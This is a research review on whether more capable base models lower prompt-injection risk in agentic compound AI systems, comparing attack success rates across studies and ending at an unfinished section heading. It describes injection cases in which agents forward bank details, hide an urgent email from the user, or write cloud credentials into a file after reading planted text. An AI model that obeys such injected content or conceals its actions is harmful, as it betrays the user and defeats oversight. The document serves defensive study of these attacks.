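# Do more capable base models reduce safety risks in compound AI systems?

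## What a compound AI system is and how its risk can be broken down

A compound AI system combines several interacting parts, such as language models, search tools, databases and ordinary program code. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. When it is connected to other parts, it can look up an order, run a program or send a message, and its mistakes then have effects outside the conversation. Developers regularly replace the model with a more capable one, but whether this makes the system safer also depends on the other parts.

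The term "compound AI system" comes from a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the post's definition, "systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components", and notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), further training of a language model does not produce a compound system, because it refines the model without connecting it to anything else. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds the idea of control logic, which determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the results are combined.

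Improving one component of a compound system does not guarantee a better system, even on ordinary tasks. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, studied systems that divide a task among several model calls. Choosing a suitable model for each call raised accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout. In one case study, a model found the right entry in a table every time but got a simple comparison of decimals wrong, while another model had the opposite weakness. Their analysis assumes that a better model at one step never makes another step worse, though they acknowledge that this does not always hold. The assumption is even harder to defend for safety, because a step can do its own job well and still pass an attacker's text to the next step.

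### The parts of an email assistant

An email assistant that reads messages, searches files and sends replies is an example of a compound AI system. When a user asks it to answer the suppliers who wrote that morning, the software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "list messages" or "search files". The model produces a call to list the morning's messages, the harness runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model produces its next step, perhaps a search for a price list. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

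An agent is a system in which the model chooses actions in a loop and sees their results. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish agents from workflows, in which the program fixes the steps in advance. This difference matters for security. Lee and colleagues formally describe a compound system as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose connections switch on or off depending on the query and the intermediate results. In the email assistant, a stranger's message is one such intermediate result, so it can change which tool runs next.

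An agent's short-term memory is the text of the current task, up to the length that the model can process at once. Its long-term memory persists between sessions and might hold the user's preferred sign-off or a record of earlier dealings with a supplier. In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker plants content in long-term memory that alters the agent's later behaviour. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that every component that extends what an agent can do also gives attackers another way in. Their review of architectures and known attacks makes this plausible but doesn't measure how much the risk increases.

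Two assistants with identical parts can differ in authority, meaning what the user and the developer permit them to read, change and send. For example, one might be allowed only to draft replies for the user to check, while another might be allowed to send replies itself and open the finance folder.

The base model is the language model that drives the system, as the developer deploys it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the product of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Later stages make that network suitable for a product such as an email assistant, so the wider sense fits the question of what happens when a developer swaps models. The same report distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines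 several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

### How a message becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads while working for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to place text where the system will read it. For example, an attacker who knows only a user's email address can send instructions to that user's email assistant.

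Suppose the attacker poses as a supplier and sends a message telling the assistant to find a file of bank details and forward it. If the assistant starts to follow those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it. The attack may still fail because the assistant searches the wrong folder, loses track of the task or lacks permission to open the file. The completion rate is the share of hijacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Greshake and colleagues noticed early on that an attacker might need to state only a goal, because the model could work out the steps. Users also want models that are good at working out steps.

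Some hijacks leave little for the user to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A spoofed marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, and the user misses the deadline. In most of the paper's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in the final answer. By that criterion, attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. An ASR always depends on the study's criterion, and counting every first step towards the attacker's goal would give a higher figure for the same behaviour.

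A model able to summarise a contract still cannot tell a supplier's message from its user's orders. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written application runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it, and that one sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the typical model call as one in which the system joins all the inputs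 into a single piece of text.

Developers mark text with role tags that label each passage's source, such as the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles more weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how models represent a passage's source. They trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation. In one open-weight model, text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability, whether the researchers tagged it correctly or as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

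David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. At worst, he argues, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow, so the system's permissions matter as much as the model. His architectural argument rules out a guarantee against hijacking, but newer models could still be hijacked much less often, and only measurement can show how much less.

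### What "a better model" can mean

A developer who installs a better model in the email assistant may be changing the model's capability, its safety training or how much it reasons at run time. Most new releases change all three at once.

Capability is how well a model does legitimate tasks, and researchers usually measure it by a benchmark score. Higher capability could lower or raise risk. A stronger model may be quicker to recognize that a supplier should not be asking for bank details, or it may be better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when more capable models do worse on a given measure.

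Safety training is the part of post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions from sources without authority. It is not always clear what the model learns from this training. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies a passage as outside content, and so ignores any command in it, from a model that has memorised what common attacks look like. Both would pass a test built from well-known attacks, but only the first can be expected to resist an unfamiliar one. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on how the target or its defences respond, is therefore a more demanding test than a fixed list of known attacks.

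When a model reasons at run time, it generates intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at run time. Developers also have some control over how much a model reasons, so two developers can run the same model quite differently.

All this complicates comparisons between models. Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off to make their comparison fairer, but three of the 13 models still ran with it on. If a newer model resists more attacks than an older one, its greater capability may explain little of the improvement, and later fine-tuning or a change to its reasoning setting may undo some of that improvement.

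### Expected harm as a product

For attacks that arrive through content, one can write the expected harm as a product of four factors:

**expected harm = exposures × probability of hijack × completion rate × severity**

An exposure is one occasion when the agent reads an attacker's content. The probability of hijack is the chance that the agent then starts to follow that content. Severity is the average damage from a completed attack, measured in whatever unit the deployer chooses. It depends heavily on authority.

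The figures below are invented. They compare a weak and a strong model in the email assistant over 1,000 exposures.

| | Weak model | Strong model, same authority | Strong model, wider authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hijack | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Hijacked runs | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Completion rate | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Completed attacks | 40 | 18 | 18 |
| Severity per completed attack | 1 | 1 | 5 |
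| Expected harm | 40 | 18 | 90 |

With the same authority, the strong model is safer, but expected harm falls by less than the hijack rate does. The attacker hijacks the strong model a tenth as often, but once hijacked, it completes the attacker's task 4.5 times as often, so expected harm falls by 55%. If the user trusts the strong model enough to let it send mail unsupervised and open the finance folder, severity rises to 5 and expected harm is more than double that of the weak model. At its current hijack rate, the strong model is safer only if severity stays below about 2.2. At a severity of 5, its hijack rate would have to fall below about 0.9%. Whether the strong model reduces risk therefore depends not only on the hijack rate but also on whether the comparison holds authority fixed. A model swap doesn't force the user to grant wider authority, but the prospect of handing over more work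 is often the reason for the swap.

The product is a way to keep track of the factors, which are not independent. For a single kind of exposure, multiplying the probability of hijack by the completion rate is exact, because the completion rate counts only hijacked runs. Errors arise when one multiplies averages taken across different kinds of exposure. Suppose that, in the last column, half of the 1,000 exposures occur in mailboxes where severity is 1 and the hijack rate is 1%, and half in mailboxes where severity is 9 and the hijack rate is 3%, perhaps because attackers put more effort into the valuable ones. The average severity is still 5 and the average hijack rate is still 2%, but the expected harm is 126 rather than the 90 obtained by multiplying the averages.

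In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, adapt a formula that banks use for credit losses. They take expected harm to be roughly the probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius. The probability grows over a session. If each of T steps carries a hazard h, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T, so a hazard of 0.1% per step gives about 1% over ten steps and 9.5% over a hundred. (They describe this growth as faster than linear in T, but under the formula it is slightly slower.) Severity falls as the chance of detecting the harm in time and undoing it rises. A message wrongly marked as read is easy to restore, but a file of bank details sent to a stranger can't be recalled. Blast radius is what an action can reach, including permissions that go unused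 until an attacker finds them.

Their probability term covers an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks, and it does not separate the chance that an agent is hijacked from the chance that it then finishes the attacker's task. This separation matters for model upgrades because a stronger model may lower one chance and raise the other. The four-factor version makes the separation but combines reversibility and reach into a single severity figure.

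Nagaraj and Lee also quantify the effect of dependence between factors. A single attack can make harmful actions more likely, suppress detection and extend the agent's reach at the same time. In their simulation, true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages, and attacks occurred in only 3% of all sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the simulation is evidence that multiplying the averages underestimates harm, but not of how large the error would be in any real deployment.

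## Do more capable models resist injected instructions better?

Of the risk factors, a more capable base model seems most likely to lower the probability of hijack. A single upgrade usually changes more than capability, so several research groups have attacked a dozen or more models under the same conditions and checked whether those with higher benchmark scores resisted better. They found a weak tendency for higher-scoring models to resist better, and large differences between models of similar capability.

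### The first large competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make agents break their deployment rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside content worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

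Zou and colleagues compared each model's vulnerability with its score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but with too many exceptions for the score to predict vulnerability reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored well above it on capability benchmarks, yet it was not correspondingly harder to attack. When the researchers ran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. For the models of early 2025, greater robustness mostly meant that a persistent attacker needed more attempts.

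### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan competition that dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent called tools such as email or shopping functions, in 15 it worked on a software repository, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks. The reported rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

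Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The participant could read the conversation, knew the exact action that the agent had to take, and wrote text for one marked place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a configuration file. The agent then had one turn to respond, but could make several tool calls in that turn.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with 7 as the threshold. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Thirty-two scenarios used both methods, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

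Participants could try out drafts before submitting one for judgement, and the ASR counts every draft as an attempt. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of 19,600 attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and in 0.5% of 12,000 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable. Even so, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate. In the company's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that 0.5% is still a serious problem because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That is fair for an agent under constant attack, but the rate applies to text written by a motivated attacker, and most incoming mail is not.

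The test conditions could make these rates either too high or too low. A deployed system should do better because real attackers rarely see the conversation they are trying to disrupt, and because Gray Swan asked for the filters that some developers place around their models to be off. But real attackers can also continue over several turns. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports on 15 commercial models that the networking company Cisco tested with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Single-turn attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Multi-turn attacks reversed the order, succeeding 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 16.2% of the time against Opus 4.6. Cisco sent its prompts directly to the models instead of hiding them in content that an agent was reading,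 so its results only suggest that a single-turn ranking may not hold for multi-turn attacks.

### What thirteen models can establish

Dziemian and colleagues plotted ASR against scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and found a correlation (r) of −0.31. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). If capability and ASR were unrelated, about three in ten samples of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong.

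A sample of 13 models is too small to rule out an effect of capability on ASR. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 in a sample this size runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. At the lower end, capability would account for more than half of the variation in ASR, a strong benefit. At the upper end, more capable models would be modestly more vulnerable. With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 in either direction would be statistically significant. A study would need around 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31.

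Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 13 models as independent. Three are Claude models, two are GPT-5 models and two are Amazon Nova models. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so a second Claude model adds less information than a model from a new developer would.

Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust. The ASR was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The comparison is not quite equal, because Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two ran with it off. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite likewise had a higher GPQA score and a lower ASR than the older Nova 1 Premier.

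The pattern is less clear between developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Part of this gap arises because Kimi K2 can't process images, so it wasn't tested in the graphical scenarios. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. Without the graphical scenarios, Gemini would still have been the most vulnerable model, but by a much smaller margin.

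Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The company summarizes this as "Smarter ≠ safer". The data support the claim that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate, but they don't show whether greater capability lowers that rate when everything else stays the same.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

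Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that succeed against one model work on others. They took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on the 13 original models and two additional ones. They arranged the results in a matrix, with rows for the model each attack first succeeded against and columns for the model they reran it on.

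Attacks that had beaten the most robust models were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Replacing a weak model with a robust one will stop most of the attacks that work on weak models. It protects less against a skilled attacker who targets the robust model directly, and the attacks they find will probably work on many other systems too. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, needed only small changes to succeed against nine models in 21 scenarios.

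Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. But some of the asymmetry may reflect how easy certain models are to attack. Across the full set, 53% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, whatever their source, and 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 are a small sample from which to infer a deeper weakness.

In the rerun, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison disadvantages the older model, because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it once. But even if all 344 worked again, the remaining attacks must have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore much harder to beat with existing attacks. The competition did not include Gemini 3 Pro, so no participant had tried to write new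 attacks for it.

### Whether the agent reveals the attack

If an agent takes a harmful action but mentions it in its reply, the user may still be able to limit the damage. The two judges assess the action and its concealment separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the second judge found that it concealed the action in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts. The share of harmful actions that models concealed followed no consistent pattern across developers, but within the Claude family it fell as capability rose.

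| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (harmful action and concealment) | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Share of harmful actions that also passed the second judge | 41.9% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
| Implied rate of harmful actions | about 3.1% | about 2.7% | about 2.1% |

The last row is the first divided by the second, and it is approximate because some scenarios used only one judge. The Claude models differ less on this measure than in ASR. Haiku's ASR is 2.6 times that of Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. The rest of the gap is because Opus's replies more often gave the attack away or failed another of the attacker's criteria, which helps little if nobody reads the agent's replies.

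The two rates do not always move together. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took harmful actions less often than Nova 1 Premier but satisfied the second judge in a larger share of those cases, 37.8% compared with 33.2%.

### Agents that work through a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models against a fixed set of 56 attacks instead of human attackers. The agents worked inside isolated containers on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software, and issued one command per turn through a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent. The researchers wrote the attacks and planted them in files, settings and program output that the agent might read. The attacks aimed to steal or alter data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software. The experiment produced 26,220 attacked runs, excluding those with added defences.

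In one run, GPT-4o-mini had to remove insecure cryptography from a Python project. The output of its first command contained a fake audit notice claiming that the work was blocked until someone verified the project's Amazon cloud credentials. The agent read the credentials, wrote them into a project file and then returned to its task.

A language model judged whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions, which is close to this report's definition of a hijack. Separate scripts checked for concrete results, such as a stolen file or a changed credential, which is closer to a completed attack. The average attack success rate was 19.6% when measured by the judge and 15.4% when measured by the scripts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the 19 models under test. In a sample chosen to include extra disputed cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators found that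 the agent had complied.

Nguyen and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its correlation with the judge's ASR was −0.28, close to the Gray Swan figure and just as uncertain. Based on the 16 of 19 models shown in their plot, the interval is about −0.68 to 0.25. Pooling the two studies as if all 29 data points were independent narrows it only to about −0.61 to 0.11. The plot leaves out GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The two GPT models were among the best at the ordinary tasks, but GPT-5 was more vulnerable than average and GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable, so it is hard to guess how including them would change the result.

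The results for individual models vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Ordinary tasks that passed their tests | ASR, language-model judge | ASR, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

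GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-5-Nano and about three times as vulnerable to injected instructions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated these instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the requested work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, according to the judge, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

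Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate according to the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a cost limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to follow an injected instruction. Sonnet did account for 13 of the 14 reviewed runs in which an agent explicitly identified the injection, though no agent completed the user's task in any of the 14.

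Capability can also be measured by the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that pass their tests when the model is not under attack. Across the 18 models with results for unattacked runs, this share has almost no correlation with the judge's ASR (r ≈ 0.03) but a positive correlation with the ASR from the scripts (r ≈ 0.53, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.80). Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, the most vulnerable model, the second correlation falls to about 0.44. This pattern would be expected if more capable agents were hijacked about as often as weaker ones but finished the attacker's task more often. It is not strong evidence, because the scripts sometimes flag a harmless action that resembles the attack, and a more active agent may trigger more of these false alarms.

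Models that took more steps on the ordinary tasks tended to have higher ASRs (r ≈ 0.50), perhaps because they read more material and so were more exposed to injected instructions. But within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise, so run length may not be the cause.

These rates all come from one harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a compromise and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses. The attack worked again in 102 of them, or 22.4%. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Claude Code.

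The change of harness probably accounts for only part of this drop. Some attacks fail on a second try even when nothing has changed, as Dziemian and colleagues found when they reran attacks on the same models they had succeeded against before. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% across its attacked runs in the main experiment. An agent that makes little progress may never reach the attacker's instructions. The replay used only combinations that had already succeeded, so it could not find attacks that work only in the commercial harnesses. An ASR from one harness is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in another, and the ranking of models may also change.

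### Why developer and generation obscure the effect of capability

Differences between developers can hide a benefit of capability or create the appearance of one. As an invented example, suppose developer A trains its models heavily against injection, and two of them score 60 and 80 on a capability benchmark with ASRs of 2% and 1%. Developer B does less of this training, and its models score 70 and 90 with ASRs of 8% and 6%. Each developer's more capable model is safer, but across all four models the correlation between capability and ASR is about 0.2, so capability appears slightly harmful. If developer B had the weaker models instead, the same difference in training would make capability look more protective than it is. The real studies mix developers in the same way.

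Developers also differ in their access to attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models, which the developer can use to make later versions more robust. Anthropic, whose models did best in the 2026 competition, proposed the event and advised on its design. Participants saw only anonymised model names, so they could not favour a particular developer. But a developer this interested in prompt injection has probably also trained its models against it, so the Claude models' low ASRs may be due more to that training than to their capability.

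Comparing models from a single developer removes some of these differences, but not the effect of model generation. The fall from 45% to 16% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro could come from greater capability or from different training. In INFUSE, Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 10.4%, about half that of the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but it also belongs to a newer generation.

Comparisons are cleaner between models of different sizes from the same generation, and INFUSE includes two such pairs of open-weight models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the ASR fell from 18.7% at 12 billion parameters to 13.8% at 27 billion. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 20.9% at 14 billion to 25.7% at 32 billion. The larger Qwen model was not clearly better at the ordinary tasks, so this increase may reflect size more than capability.

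Results for newer models are similarly uneven on a related measure. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures how far agents' scores fall when researchers disturb their interactions in controlled ways, which tests general robustness and not necessarily resistance to attack. On average, the three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much of their performance as the others. But on one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash differed more than tenfold in how much they lost, even though they are only one point apart on the capability index.

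INFUSE compares two Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, which differ only in having additional training against prompt injection. This training reduced the ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Before the training, the larger model was no safer than the smaller one. These results are for fixed attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, where people could adapt their attacks, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model was in the open-weight group, which was generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

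## What safety training and reasoning add to capability

In INFUSE, additional training against prompt injection more than halved the success rate of attacks on two Llama models without changing their size. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more of this training. Their improved resistance could come from either, or from capability making the training more effective.

### Ranking instructions by source

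Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions take precedence. In OpenAI's version, the system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message and then the user's, while text returned by tools has no authority of its own. Each training example contains a conflict. For example, the developer forbids an email assistant from forwarding attachments, and the user then asks it to forward one. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked message. If the conflicting instruction is hidden in an email, the model should respond as if the instruction weren't there.

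OpenAI compared GPT-5 Mini with a version that had received extra training of this kind. The training raised the score for handling conflicts between developer and user instructions from 0.83 to 0.95, and between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95. The score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, stayed at 0.83. The training therefore changed which instructions the model followed without making it measurably more capable. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

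These scores measure conflicts between messages, which is only part of the problem with injected text. A model also has to recognise that a passage came from a tool, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by the passage's style instead of its tag.

### Training on successful attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for adversarial training of agents. An attacker model writes prompt injections, and the developer plants them in the emails, web pages and other tool results of simulated tasks. The developer keeps the injections that succeed and retrains the agent on them in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when the same task contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task with the injection present and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task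 without carrying out the attacker's.

The reward depends on the user's task because an agent could otherwise learn to stop whenever it reads anything suspicious. Even so, the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks after training. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%, depending on the method and the attacks used, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61.9% to between 49.5% and 60.8%. Some of an agent's resistance to attacks after such training may therefore come from doing less.

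### Model size before and after adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most controlled test of model size. It reports attacks on models of many sizes before and after adversarial training. The models included ten from the Pythia family, which share an architecture and training data and range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. Most of the tests used the models as classifiers, for example to separate spam from ordinary email. An attack counted as successful only if it changed an answer the model had previously got right, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rate. The main attack, GCG, uses access to the model's internals to adjust ten tokens at the end of a text until the answer changes.

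Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly inconsistent, but larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues believe this is because the chat models had already received safety training.

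Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they created 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round takes more compute for a larger model. Models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it, so larger models may have needed fewer rounds partly because they started with an advantage.

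Model size helped more clearly when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against attack strings at the end of a text, larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. None of the models reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. This matters for deployed agents because attackers can use a format that the developer did not train against.

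At each model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed. Larger models took more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

INFUSE reports a similar result for agents. The larger of its two Llama models was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller one before SecAlign training and less vulnerable after it. With only two models, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that larger models benefit more from safety training.

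Later training can also weaken resistance. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that safety fell after two common stages of post-training, one that fits the model to people's preferences between answers and one that rewards it for answers a program can check. The tests used harmful requests from users instead of injected text, so they are only indirect evidence about hijacking. But rewarding checkable answers is a common way to improve reasoning, so an upgrade could raise capability while weakening the effects of earlier safety training.

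### When more attack data does not help

He et al. tested whether training an agent on more successful attacks makes it more robust. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three attacks it had not been trained on against 40 new tasks and recorded the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

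| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection produced the less robust agent in three of the four comparisons, but each percentage is based on only 40 tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the biggest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. Even the biggest gap could plausibly arise by chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that more data makes an agent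 worse, though it does show that a much larger collection can fail to make it better.

He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. Once an attack tool succeeds by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it may reuse that trick with different wording on hundreds of tasks. To check this, they used a language model to describe how each injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They then scored how well these strategies explained attacks from another source. For both tools, this score stopped rising early, although the number of successful attacks continued to grow.

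PIPETTE gives the attack tool an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy. Agents trained with PIPETTE resisted nearly all fixed attacks, and attackers who kept revising their injections succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Qwen3-4B trained with PIPETTE also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original model. PIPETTE changes the defensive training as well as the attacks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more varied attacks.

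### Does reasoning help?

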